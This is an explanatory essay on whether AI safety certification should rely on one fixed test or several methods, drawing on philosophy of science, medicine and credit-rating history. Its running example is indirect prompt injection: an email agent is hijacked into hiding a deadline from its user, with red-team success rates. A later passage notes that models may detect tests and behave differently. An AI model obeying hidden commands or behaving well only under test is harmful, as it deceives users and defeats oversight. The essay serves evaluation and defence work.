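# Whether AI safety should rely on a single certification method or several complementary methods

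## What it means to certify an AI system as safe

In AI safety certification, an independent body examines an AI system and formally states that it meets a set of safety requirements. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices have long had such certification. The practice is new for AI, and its supporters disagree about whether the evidence should come from one test, one especially strong method, or several methods that work in different ways.

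Certification is usually among the last parts of governance to mature in a field, because it depends on standards and assessment techniques that must be developed first. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a post by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, reports this pattern consistently across cybersecurity, aerospace, nuclear safety and other sectors, based on interviews with experts.

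### Claim, threshold, evidence, assessor, verdict

The vocabulary of certification comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint international standard, defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. Certification is a third party's formal statement that the object fulfils them. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual process. Someone sets the requirements, an assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit, and a certifier decides whether the evidence is good enough and, if it is, issues the statement.

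Suppose a company wants to connect an AI agent to its email and customer databases. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on a great deal of text) that can also operate software tools. This one can read and send email, and look up and change customer records. It is useful because it acts on whatever arrives in the inbox, but that is also the main danger, since anyone can write to the company. An attacker can hide commands in an ordinary-looking email, and the agent may carry them out. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to the way such agents take in trusted instructions and outside data as one combined input.

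*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. One message, disguised as marketing, contains an instruction to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent does both, and the user sees nothing wrong with the summary and misses the deadline.

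"This agent is safe" is too vague a claim to certify. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects more specific claims, for example that a system is safe when authorised employees use it on text from internal sources, or that it can run only the tools on an approved list. The claim about internal sources would be useless for the email agent, which reads mail from strangers. A better claim might be that this version of the agent, with these tools, does not send customer records outside the company unless an employee approves. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the general point with a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety.

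The claim also needs a threshold, because no one can promise that a failure will never happen. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which deals with catastrophic risk, gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability over a whole period of deployment and recommends lower figures for worse outcomes. For the email agent, the threshold might be a rate of successful attacks, but it would also need to specify how many attempts an attacker gets and how much damage the attacks do. CAISI's staff tried five kinds of attack on an agent and succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt each. When they allowed 25 attempts, the average rose to 80%. A limit of 60%, which is far too lenient, would pass that agent if attackers got one attempt and fail it if they got 25. The average also combined attacks that did very different amounts of damage, from sending a harmless email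 to running a malicious program.

Whether an assessment can lead to certification depends on who does it. When a developer vouches for its own agent, ISO/IEC calls the statement a declaration. An outside consultant whom the developer hires and controls still counts as the developer. Checks by a company that wants to buy the agent are second-party activity, because the buyer has an interest as a user. Only a body that is independent of the developer and has no interest as a user can certify the agent. Another body may assess the certifier's competence, which is called accreditation.

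Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the certifier decides only whether anyone has *demonstrated* that the agent fulfils the requirements, so a refusal can simply mean that the evidence fell short. A certifier can also make mistakes, either by certifying an unsafe system (false acceptance) or by refusing a safe one (false rejection). A certificate is not a legal guarantee, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw it. Being able to do so matters a lot for the email agent, because its developer may change the underlying model without telling the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to lapse automatically when its assumptions stop holding.

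### Four ways of examining the agent

What an assessor can learn depends partly on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) sorts access into categories that are now widely used. With black-box access, assessors can send the system inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, and white-box access covers the full system. Assessors may also get "outside-the-box" access, which is background information about the system. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds time as a separate factor, with good reason, since two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

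Behavioural evaluation means judging a system by its outputs on chosen inputs or tasks, without looking inside it. The most familiar form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares benchmarking to a student sitting an exam. For the email agent, an assessor could use AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates a workplace, a travel service, a Slack account and a bank. Each scenario pairs a user's legitimate request with a malicious task hidden in the data. If the agent completes the malicious task, it counts as hijacked. The assessor needs only black-box access, because the test uses the agent's replies and its tool calls (the commands it issues to the mail system or the database). How far such results carry over to real use is disputed.

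Red-teaming is a search, by people or software, for inputs or situations that make a system behave harmfully. It too usually relies on the system's outputs, but the red team changes its attacks in response to what it sees. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish benchmarking, which holds conditions constant so that systems can be compared fairly, from adversarial testing, which looks for the worst case.

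Standard attacks and attacks designed for a specific model can produce very different results on the same agent. CAISI's staff ran AgentDojo's standard attacks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024 that is now long out of date, and the best attack succeeded 11% of the time. They then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to devise attacks for that model, using some of the workplace tasks and reserving others for the final measurement. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the reserved tasks.

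More recent models have been tested in larger searches for attacks. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. These rates average over all attempts, while CAISI's 81% is the success rate of its single best attack, so they are not comparable. In 34 of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack also counted as a success only if the agent's final reply met certain conditions, which always included hiding the attack from the user. However, participants could read the agent's conversation before writing their attacks, which real attackers can seldom do.

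Interpretability methods study a model's internal activity to explain or predict its behaviour. An assessor would run the email agent on pairs of messages, identical except that one contains a hidden command, and record the activations, which are the numbers the model computes between input and output. The assessor would then look for a pattern that appears when the model treats text inside an email as an order. If there is one, the assessor can suppress it and check whether the hijacking stops. This requires at least grey-box access to the activations. Methods that trace causes through the whole network or retrain the model require white-box access. Few outside assessors have such access. Charnock and colleagues report that companies often restrict them to black-box access, and that deeper access brings some risk of leaking trade secrets.

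Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a precisely written specification. For the email agent, the easiest part to verify is probably the ordinary code between the language model and the mail server, which decides which commands go through. An assessor with that code, and a specification such as "no message containing a customer record goes to an outside address without a recorded approval", could try to prove that the code never breaks the rule, whatever the model produces. The assessor reasons about every possible input at once, including attacks that no one has invented yet, without observing any behaviour. But the proof shows only that the code follows the written rule, which the agent from the competition would not have broken by marking the deadline email as read. To prove something about the model itself, the assessor would need its weights (the numbers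 set by training) and an exact definition of the behaviour to rule out.

### From a test score to a safety case

Suppose the email agent resists 98% of the attacks in a fixed test. The company still has to work out whether those attacks resemble the ones the agent will face, whether the agent had the same tools in the test as it will have at work, and what happens in the other 2% of cases. CSET stresses that safety evaluations measure proxies for a risk, not the risk itself, so someone has to supply the reasoning connecting the two.

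A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee and colleagues divide it into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is a test result or other artefact that establishes a fact. An argument is the rule that justifies inferring the claim from the evidence.

For the email agent, the top claim might be that customer records will not leak through it at more than a stated rate during the next year. One argument for this claim could combine the proof about the permission code with the assumption that employees read what they approve. Another could combine the red team's failure to extract records with the assumption that real attackers will be no better than the red team. Engineers call each of these combinations of evidence and assumptions an argument leg. A score can serve as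 evidence in a leg, but it doesn't supply the assumptions. A safety case states them explicitly, so an assessor can challenge them. Clymer and colleagues also propose that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", because the author of a safety case may leave out a danger and the reader may not notice.

A safety case can take the proper form without showing that the system is safe. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that many safety cases rested on the claim that a system was "no worse than the baseline" without establishing that the baseline was safe. At most a tenth of the studies tied their claims to monitoring after release. The safety case format also doesn't specify how many methods a certifier needs, so a case can consist of a single argument based on one proof or one test.

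### One method, one standard, one certifier

People who call for "one certification for AI" may want assessors to gather evidence in one way, everyone to work to one written standard, or a single body to issue all the certificates. Someone can want any one of these without the others.

A standard is a published document that fixes requirements, procedures or thresholds in advance. Carnahan and Phelps point out that it can describe the product, the method for assessing it, or how the certification programme is run. A standard for water pipes can prescribe copper of a given gauge, or it can set the pressure a pipe must withstand and how to test it, and leave the material to the manufacturer.

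One standard can require several methods. A standard for email agents might require every developer's agent to score below a fixed limit on a common test, undergo two weeks of red-teaming by outsiders and have a proof about its permission code. Conversely, certifiers could use one method without a common standard if they all ran the same test but each set its own pass mark. Documents that companies sign up to can also leave the method open. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice.

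The number of certifiers is a separate choice. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, sets up a single scheme for products used at work and recognises many private laboratories to carry it out. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for the most advanced AI developers, with many private auditors under one "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. These auditors would follow a standardised process and report against four common levels of assurance, but would choose their own methods. A government could also do the opposite, giving one national institute the sole right to certify and letting it choose its methods case by case, with no published standard.

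There are three main positions on method. Some people want one fixed test for every system, so that results are comparable and no developer can negotiate over the evidence. Others would rely on one method strong enough to settle the matter by itself, either a mathematical proof or a full account of a model's internals. A third group wants behavioural evaluation, red-teaming and interpretability used together, with none replacing the others. The three groups disagree about how much any one kind of test can prove, whether methods that look different share weaknesses and so fail together, and how a certifier should reach one verdict when results conflict. Results would conflict if, for example, the email agent passed its fixed test and a red team later extracted the customer database from it.

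## One method or many in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science have argued for about a century over a question similar to the one AI safety certifiers face. Methodological monists hold that one method, or one kind of method, should govern inquiry. Methodological pluralists hold that inquiry needs several methods and that none should replace the rest. Views vary widely within both groups. In a review of *Scientific Pluralism*, a 2006 collection of essays, the philosopher of biology David Hull complained that no two advocates of pluralism seemed to mean the same thing by the word.

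### What a shared method offers

The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who gathered around Moritz Schlick in the 1920s, wanted a unified science. *The Scientific Conception of the World* (Hahn, Neurath and Carnap, 1929) sets out the group's programme. Researchers in different fields would connect their results through a neutral symbolic language and a single system of concepts, and a factual claim would count as meaningful only if someone could trace it back to simple statements about experience. The main benefit the Circle expected was agreement, which it demanded because it thought people who state their claims clearly enough can eventually settle their differences. The paper also says that one member could often take over another's work, and a certification scheme needs roughly the same from its assessors.

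The Circle did not ask everyone to use the same techniques. The philosopher Ian Hacking later pointed out that "scientific method" can mean a way of justifying claims or a way of finding things out, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021), Carnap cared only about justification. Neurath's reasons were practical. Controlling a forest fire requires combining chemical, biological and sociological laws, and he hoped that a common language would make this easier. A certifier could likewise let a red team and a mathematician work in their own ways, as long as both report results that bear on the same claim about the email agent. But Carnap's project failed, and no one has since produced a complete account of how evidence supports claims across the sciences, so a certifier has no general formula to borrow for weighing a proof against a red team's report.

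Thomas Kuhn (1962) drew on history to argue for working in one way. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he used "paradigm" for a scientific achievement that a community accepts as the model for its further work. Before Newton, students of light belonged to competing schools. Each writer had to build the subject from its foundations and could choose fairly freely which observations to explain, so they wrote as much to argue with rival schools as to investigate light. The study of electricity was in a similar state in the early eighteenth century. Few early accounts mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the effect seemed mechanical and no theory made it important.

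That changed once most researchers studying electricity had accepted Benjamin Franklin's theory. They stopped arguing about fundamentals, designed special equipment and took on more precise work. Kuhn's best example is probably Coulomb, who found the law of force between electric charges. Earlier experimenters had measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no consistent pattern. Coulomb already believed that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance, so he knew which force to measure and built a different apparatus to measure it.

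Kuhn acknowledged that a paradigm restricts what scientists notice and accept. Phenomena that do not fit it "are often not seen at all", and scientists are often intolerant of new theories. He thought the restriction worthwhile because it forces scientists to study a small part of nature in great depth, and because they loosen it when the paradigm stops working. In a later chapter, *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, he added that a community with a paradigm selects problems it can assume have solutions, and may ignore socially important ones that it cannot state in its own terms. He compared the selected problems to jigsaws. If someone mixes pieces from two boxes, there may be no picture to complete, so failing to complete it is not a test of the solver's skill. The certifier of an AI agent may be in this position, since there is no guarantee that current methods can determine whether the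 agent is safe.

AI research also looks more like optics before Newton than electricity after Franklin. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, apply Kuhn's ideas to the field and find two rival conceptions of intelligence, often unstated. Some researchers treat intelligence as a single capacity that they can measure in any system. They tend to combine results from many domains into one score and to look for a unified way of making AI safe. Others see many separate capacities that depend on context, and prefer separate evaluations and safeguards for each domain. The two camps interpret the same performance curves differently. Oldenburg and her colleagues describe a spectrum with many people in the middle, so the split is less sharp than the one between schools of optics. Still, a body that chose one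 aggregate test today would be taking a side in an unresolved dispute.

### Pluralism, temporary or permanent

Paul Feyerabend, the most radical critic of fixed methods, denied in *Against Method* (1993, first published in 1975) that the sciences have any common structure. He argued that for any rule of method, there are developments that the rule's own supporters praise but that show the rule does more harm than good. He concluded that a procedure's past success is no reason to impose it on an unsolved problem. Numerical measurement, for example, has often worked, but it ran into trouble even in celestial mechanics, where researchers studying the stability of the planetary system turned to qualitative mathematics. Feyerabend called the idea of running science by fixed and universal rules "both unrealistic and pernicious". He described his best-known phrase, "anything goes", as the terrified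 exclamation of a rationalist who takes a closer look at history, not as a principle he held.

Feyerabend admitted that historical examples make his thesis plausible but do not establish it. A bigger problem with using his argument in a debate about certification is its view of when work can be judged. He compared scientists to architects whose work people can judge only after the building is finished, when it may stand up or fall down, but a certifier has to judge an AI system before it is deployed. If no procedure gives any assurance in advance, several procedures together give none either, so Feyerabend's argument counts against certification in general as much as against a single test.

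Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and Kenneth Waters, who edited *Scientific Pluralism*, took a more modest position. They rejected the assumption that science must aim at one complete account of the world, an assumption that Massimi, in a review of *Scientific Pluralism Reconsidered*, treats as the common target of all pluralists. But they did not claim that every subject needs several accounts. They argued that one has to look at the results of research on a subject to find out whether it does. On this view, whether AI safety needs several methods depends on how the methods perform on AI systems, and philosophers cannot settle it in advance.

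Hull doubted that a scientific field usually has many theories worth pursuing. In the fields he knew well, he found respectable alternatives very hard to find. Biologists have proposed more than twenty explanations of why sex evolved, he noted, yet the contributor to the collection who wrote about them investigated only three. He also thought that science would slow down appreciably if philosophers persuaded scientists to be more pluralistic, and he preferred to adjust the approach to the state of the field. His objection concerns theories more than methods, but a certifier could reasonably apply it by asking how many of the available methods are any good before requiring all of them.

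Pluralists also disagree about how long the plurality should last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Beatty and Philip Kitcher for the view that a community should keep several lines of research open until it can identify the right one. Sandra Mitchell calls this competitive pluralism and contrasts it with compatible pluralism, in which the explanations do not compete. In her work on social insects, one model of how bees divide their labour may isolate genetic differences and another may isolate learning, and each describes what its cause would do if it acted alone. In a real colony the causes act together, so a biologist who wants to explain that colony has to integrate the models. Mitchell expects the need for several models to persist because the systems are complex, but she also expects the models to fit together case by case.

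Longino is less hopeful about integration. She studied research on human behaviour and found that geneticists, neuroscientists and social scientists divide up the possible causes differently, and that each group holds constant what another wants to vary. She concludes that some of these approaches will always coexist, without merging or replacing one another. Other philosophers attribute lasting plurality to researchers' different interests and make no claim about the structure of the world.

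These positions would lead to different certification standards. If plurality is temporary, a standard should require several methods for now and set a date for reviewing whether one has become good enough to replace the others. On Mitchell's view, the email agent's test results and the measurements of its internal activity would be expected to combine into one explanation of when it obeys hidden commands. On Longino's view, they might never combine, because the two methods may not divide the behaviour into the same categories, and the certifier would then have to decide without a single explanation.

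Hasok Chang goes further and wants scientists to cultivate several systems of practice in the same field even when one is more successful. He distinguishes benefits of toleration, where different systems produce different valuable results, from benefits of interaction, where they produce something together. *Is Water H2O?* (2012) draws its evidence from nineteenth-century chemistry. Chemists knew that water contains about eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. This meant that an oxygen atom weighed about eight times as much as a hydrogen atom if water was HO, and about sixteen times as much if it was H2O. They needed the formula to work out the atomic weights and the atomic weights to work out the formula, and more careful weighing could not settle either. Different groups used the volumes in which gases combine, electrolysis, and the substitution of one element for another in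 a compound. Each approach had questionable assumptions, but by the 1860s chemists had joined several of them into a system close to the modern one.

One method has been enough in other fields. Linguists reconstructed much of Proto-Indo-European, the lost ancestor of most European and many Asian languages, mainly by comparing words in its descendants and working out regular changes of sound. Newtonian mechanics explained a great deal with one set of principles. By contrast, Adrian Currie, in *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* (2018), calls archaeologists and other historical scientists "methodological omnivores" because they draw on many methods. To reconstruct a human sacrifice at the Maya city of Tikal, researchers combined the condition of the burnt bones with chemical traces of where the victims grew up, colonial records, oral traditions and carvings. None of these would have revealed much alone.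 A single method seems to work best where it can keep extracting new evidence from the same source, and several are worth the extra effort where the evidence is thin and scattered.

It also matters whether assessors have several methods, several definitions or several problems to choose from. They can use several methods to investigate one well-defined claim, such as whether the email agent leaks customer records. They can also use several definitions of a leak, in case one is badly chosen. But if they can choose among several safety problems, they will be tempted to solve the easy ones, and the agent could pass a long list of tests that leaves out the danger the company cares about.

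### When agreement between methods counts as evidence

Many pluralists also claim that a result deserves more trust when people reach it in several independent ways. Philosophers call this robustness. The biologist Richard Levins gave the classic argument in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He thought no workable model of a living population could be general, realistic and precise at the same time, so every model has to simplify and is to that extent false. He proposed building several models of the same problem, each with different simplifications. If they all lead to the same result, it probably does not depend on the details of any one of them. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He used this approach with three models to argue that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions.

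William Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) extended the idea from models to observations, measurements and experiments. In a famous example, the physicist Jean Perrin had by 1913 assembled more than a dozen estimates of the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, based on phenomena as different as the jitter of particles in a liquid, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. The estimates roughly agreed. It is hard to think of an error that would distort estimates from such different phenomena by the same amount, and many physicists who had doubted that atoms exist came to accept that they do.

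Wimsatt also warned that robustness can be an illusion. Biologists had built a series of mathematical models of group selection, the process in which natural selection favours some groups of organisms over others. The models gave the same result, that group selection is usually too weak to matter. Michael Wade then showed that they shared simplifying assumptions that made group selection look weak. In his experiments with flour beetles, it had strong effects.

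Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober turned this kind of worry into a general objection in 1993. If three models imply the same result and we know that one of them is true, the result must be true, even if we do not know which model to believe. But Levins said that all his models were false, and it is unclear why agreement among false models should make a result more credible. The models may agree because they share an assumption, in which case we learn something about the models but nothing about nature. Orzack and Sober suspected Levins of trying to confirm a theory without observing anything. They also asked what "independent" could mean here, since rival models of one population are usually variations on a common theme.

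Levins replied in the same year that a family of models has a common core and parts that vary. If the core implies the result when combined with each variable part, and those parts cover all the reasonable possibilities, the result depends on the core alone. Biologists can then look for direct evidence that the core is true. Michael Weisberg developed a similar defence in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). He argued that comparing models shows which shared structure produces the result, but researchers still need observations to establish that a real population has that structure.

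Both replies concede that agreement between methods rules out mistakes in what the methods do differently, but not mistakes in what they share. Perrin's estimates were convincing because they had so little in common. In CAISI's hijacking tests, by contrast, agreement was misleading. The agent seemed fairly resistant to all the standard attacks, but no one had adapted them to the model, and the best attack designed for that model succeeded far more often. Calculating how much a second method adds requires probability theory, but an assessor can first list the assumptions that all the argument legs share and test them directly.

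### The example of medicine

Medicine is the closest parallel to AI certification, because doctors and regulators also have to act on incomplete evidence about complex systems. Since the 1990s, the evidence-based medicine movement has ranked types of evidence. Rankings differ in detail, but most put randomised trials, or reviews that combine them, at the top. Studies that observe patients without assigning treatments come lower, and reasoning from biological mechanisms comes near the bottom.

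In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. This tends to spread the other causes of recovery evenly across the groups, including causes no one has thought of. If the treated patients then do better by more than chance would plausibly explain, the treatment is probably responsible. An observational study cannot rely on this balance, because patients who choose a treatment may differ in unknown ways from those who do not.

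The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why many doctors distrust arguments from mechanism. Heart attack survivors with certain irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those heartbeats, so doctors prescribed them in the hope of saving lives. But the trial found that the drugs increased deaths, with 63 of the 755 patients who took them dying, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. An AI assessor makes a similar argument when they suppress a suspicious pattern inside a model and infer that the model is now safe.

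Nancy Cartwright accepts that randomised trials are powerful but denies that they always rank above other methods. In *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007) she distinguishes methods that clinch a conclusion from methods that vouch for it. When a clinching method, such as an ideal randomised trial, gives a positive result, the conclusion follows deductively, provided that the method's assumptions hold. Vouching methods, which include many observational and historical studies, support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Clinching methods need strict assumptions and deliver narrow conclusions. A positive trial result shows that the treatment worked for some of the participants. To conclude that it will work for other people, a doctor needs further knowledge, and usually some of that knowledge comes from methods that only vouch.

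Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie illustrate the gap in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) with a nutrition programme that taught mothers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu how to feed their children better. It appeared to succeed there, but a similar programme in Bangladesh did not. One explanation is that in many Bangladeshi households men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so teaching the mothers changed little. A proof about the email agent's permission code has a similar limit. It clinches a conclusion about the code, but only weaker evidence can show whether employees read the messages they approve. A certifier who accepted only clinching methods would have to leave that question out of the certificate.

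Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that to establish that one thing causes another in medicine, researchers normally need evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism. A correlation may have a hidden common cause, and a mechanism may make no overall difference because another process cancels its effect. They discuss Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1847 made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic disinfect their hands and saw deaths from childbed fever fall sharply. Many colleagues remained unconvinced, partly because an acceptable explanation of how dirty hands caused the disease came only later, with germ theory.

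The example can also count against the thesis, since mothers died while doctors waited for a mechanism. Critics such as Jeremy Howick add that doctors used aspirin and general anaesthetics successfully long before anyone could explain how they worked. Phyllis Illari replied in 2011 that the thesis requires only evidence *that* a mechanism exists, not a full description of it. She also pointed out that the two kinds of evidence need not come from two kinds of study. A very well-designed trial might rule out other explanations thoroughly enough to also give good reason to believe that some mechanism exists. On this reading, Russo and Williamson specify which questions a certifier should answer about an AI system, but not how many methods that takes.

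### Behaviour and internal organisation

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) make a similar argument about AI in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They argue that behavioural testing alone cannot support general claims about safety, because there are often too many possible inputs to test them all, and a system may fail unpredictably on an input unlike any in the tests. To anticipate what a system will do in new situations, they say, researchers need to know how its parts work together. They recommend studying a trained network as a biologist studies an organism, by breaking it down into functional parts and intervening on them.

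One of their examples is CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text from the internet. Researchers could fool it by sticking a written label on an object, so that it classified an apple marked "phone" as a phone. According to Kästner and Crook, researchers could not have foreseen this through ordinary reliability testing. When researchers looked inside the network, they found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

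The example supports a weaker conclusion than the argument needs. A red-teamer with pen and paper could have discovered the same weakness without looking inside the model, though it would have been harder to tell how far the problem extended. The general argument also depends on an account of the system's whole functional organisation. A partial account has the same limitation as a partial set of tests, because the dangerous behaviour may come from a part that no one has examined. The problem Kästner and Crook raise about untested inputs is real, but it does not follow that interpretability solves it. They admit that their approach may take much more time and labour than existing techniques for explaining single outputs, and they call it a complement to rigorous testing.

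### From a scientific dispute to a verdict

Science and certification differ in ways that weaken some of these arguments and strengthen others. The most obvious difference is that certification has a deadline. William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle split water with an electric current in 1800, and no one could explain why hydrogen appeared at one wire and oxygen at the other, several inches away. Chemists worked with competing explanations for most of the century, until Svante Arrhenius combined ideas from three of the rival systems in the 1880s. Chang thinks they were wise not to choose one explanation early. But the company with the email agent cannot wait eighty years, and a certifier who leaves the question open is in practice refusing to certify the agent.

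The need for a single decision takes away some of the benefits of toleration. Two incompatible theories can both lead to useful experiments, but an agent cannot be both fit and unfit to handle customer records under the same certificate. Several methods can still supply the evidence if there is a rule for reaching one decision when their results conflict. Applying Hacking's distinction, a certifier can allow many ways of finding things out while requiring a common way of justifying the verdict.

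Mistakes also have different consequences in science and in certification. Kuhn could defend a narrow paradigm because its failures eventually pile up and scientists change course. Much of the harm is time lost by the researchers. When a certifier's method misses a kind of failure, that failure reaches customers, who did not choose the method, and a serious enough one may leave no chance to learn from it. Kuhn's scientists can also choose only the problems that their tools can solve, but a certifier cannot. In a remark about how professions form, Kuhn himself set medicine, technology and law apart from the sciences because their main purpose is to meet an external social need.

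On the other hand, certification needs a uniformity that research often does not. Two laboratories may study the same chemical in different ways and both learn something, but companies that apply for the same certificate will expect the certifier to treat them alike. If one agent faces a two-day search for attacks and another faces a two-month search, the results depend as much on the assessors as on the agents. This gives monists an argument that does not depend on a claim about how knowledge grows.

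The last difference has no close parallel in Chang's chemistry or Coulomb's physics. An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. Medicine has a milder version of the problem, because patients' expectations can change how they feel. Researchers deal with this by giving some patients a placebo and telling no one who received it. An assessor can likewise try to disguise a test, but the model may detect the disguise. Developers can also train their systems to pass a test once it is public, whether or not that makes the systems safer.

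Reactions of this kind give assessors a reason that Feyerabend and Chang did not need to consider for using several methods and keeping some of them unpredictable. They also make Orzack and Sober's objection more serious. The email agent may pass the benchmark, resist the red team and do well in a simulated office only because it behaves well whenever it detects a test. The three behavioural methods would then agree, but their agreement would be weak evidence that the agent behaves well at work. An assessor would need a method that does not assume the agent behaves the same way in tests and at work. A proof about the permission code qualifies, because it holds whatever the model produces. Measurements of the model's internal activity might also help, but only if the assessor can tell from them that the model is treating the situation as a test.

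## The case for one fixed test

The simplest way to treat certificate applicants alike is to give every system the same test. A pure fixed test uses the same tasks, conditions, scoring rule and pass mark for everyone.

### Comparable, repeatable and known in advance

Suppose the company is choosing between two developers' email agents and wants the one that better resists hidden commands. If each developer reports only its own red team's results, the company can learn very little by comparing them, because the attackers, the number of attempts and the definition of success may all differ, as they did between CAISI's tests and the public competition. A fixed test holds these constant, so a difference in score must come from the agents or from chance, and the tester can reduce the role of chance by adding tasks. If a developer changes its agent's underlying model in March, the company can also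 rerun January's test to see whether the agent has become easier to hijack.

Outsiders can repeat a fixed test. A red team's result depends partly on its members' skill and luck, so a second team might find nothing or something much worse. If the test is published, a rival or a court's expert can run the same tasks and check the certifier's score. Language models' answers vary somewhat between runs, so the two scores won't match exactly. But the tester can state how much variation to expect, and a larger gap suggests an error or fraud.

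With a fixed test, developers know the target before they build. They can run the test on every version of the agent and see how far each is from the pass mark. A developer whose agent fails after two weeks of open-ended attacks may reasonably ask what would have been enough to pass, and the certifier may not have an answer.

A fixed test is also expensive to design but cheap to run, and the design cost can be shared among many applicants. An open-ended examination needs experts every time, and Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. A start-up that builds email agents can afford an afternoon of automated testing, but if certification required a team of specialists, only the largest developers might be able to afford it.

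### Shopping for a lenient assessor

Supporters of a fixed test also want to stop developers from choosing whichever method gives them the best result. They usually cite the bond market before 2008, when banks bundled thousands of home loans together and sold bonds backed by the repayments. Most investors couldn't examine the loans themselves, so they relied on ratings from agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's. The bank selling a bond paid for its rating. It could show a planned bond to several agencies, find out roughly what rating each would give, and hire the most generous, so agencies with strict methods lost business. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of those that received it in 2006.

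Shopping for a certifier distorts the results even when every assessor is honest. Suppose three certifiers would each wrongly pass a particular unsafe email agent 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer must use one assigned certifier, the chance of a false acceptance is 10%. If the developer can try all three and publish the best result, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp analysed this effect in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) and showed that it tends to be worse for complex products, because honest assessors disagree about them more. AI agents are complex enough for this finding to apply to them.

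AI evaluators already face some of the same pressures. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new state laws on AI auditors, who says evaluators have told her they must be careful if they want companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI evaluation to bond ratings. The private auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose would choose their own methods, so developers could choose between methods as well as auditors. With one fixed test, a developer would gain little by changing assessors, because all assessors would run the same tasks and get about the same score.

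That protection fails if assessors misreport the score. In Gujarat, India, the rules specified which pollutants auditors had to measure at factories and the limits for them, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Many auditors reported readings just below the limit when the true emissions were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers changed this arrangement for a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

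The experiment partly weakens the argument from shopping, because a certifier can use several methods and still prevent shopping by taking the choice of assessor away from the developer. Siegel-Singh's remedy also changes how evaluators are paid, not which methods they use. She wants companies and governments to pool the money for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

### A standards body for frontier models

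The most prominent recent plan for common testing comes from Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind. In his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026, he proposes a US standards body for "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones. He would base it on FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

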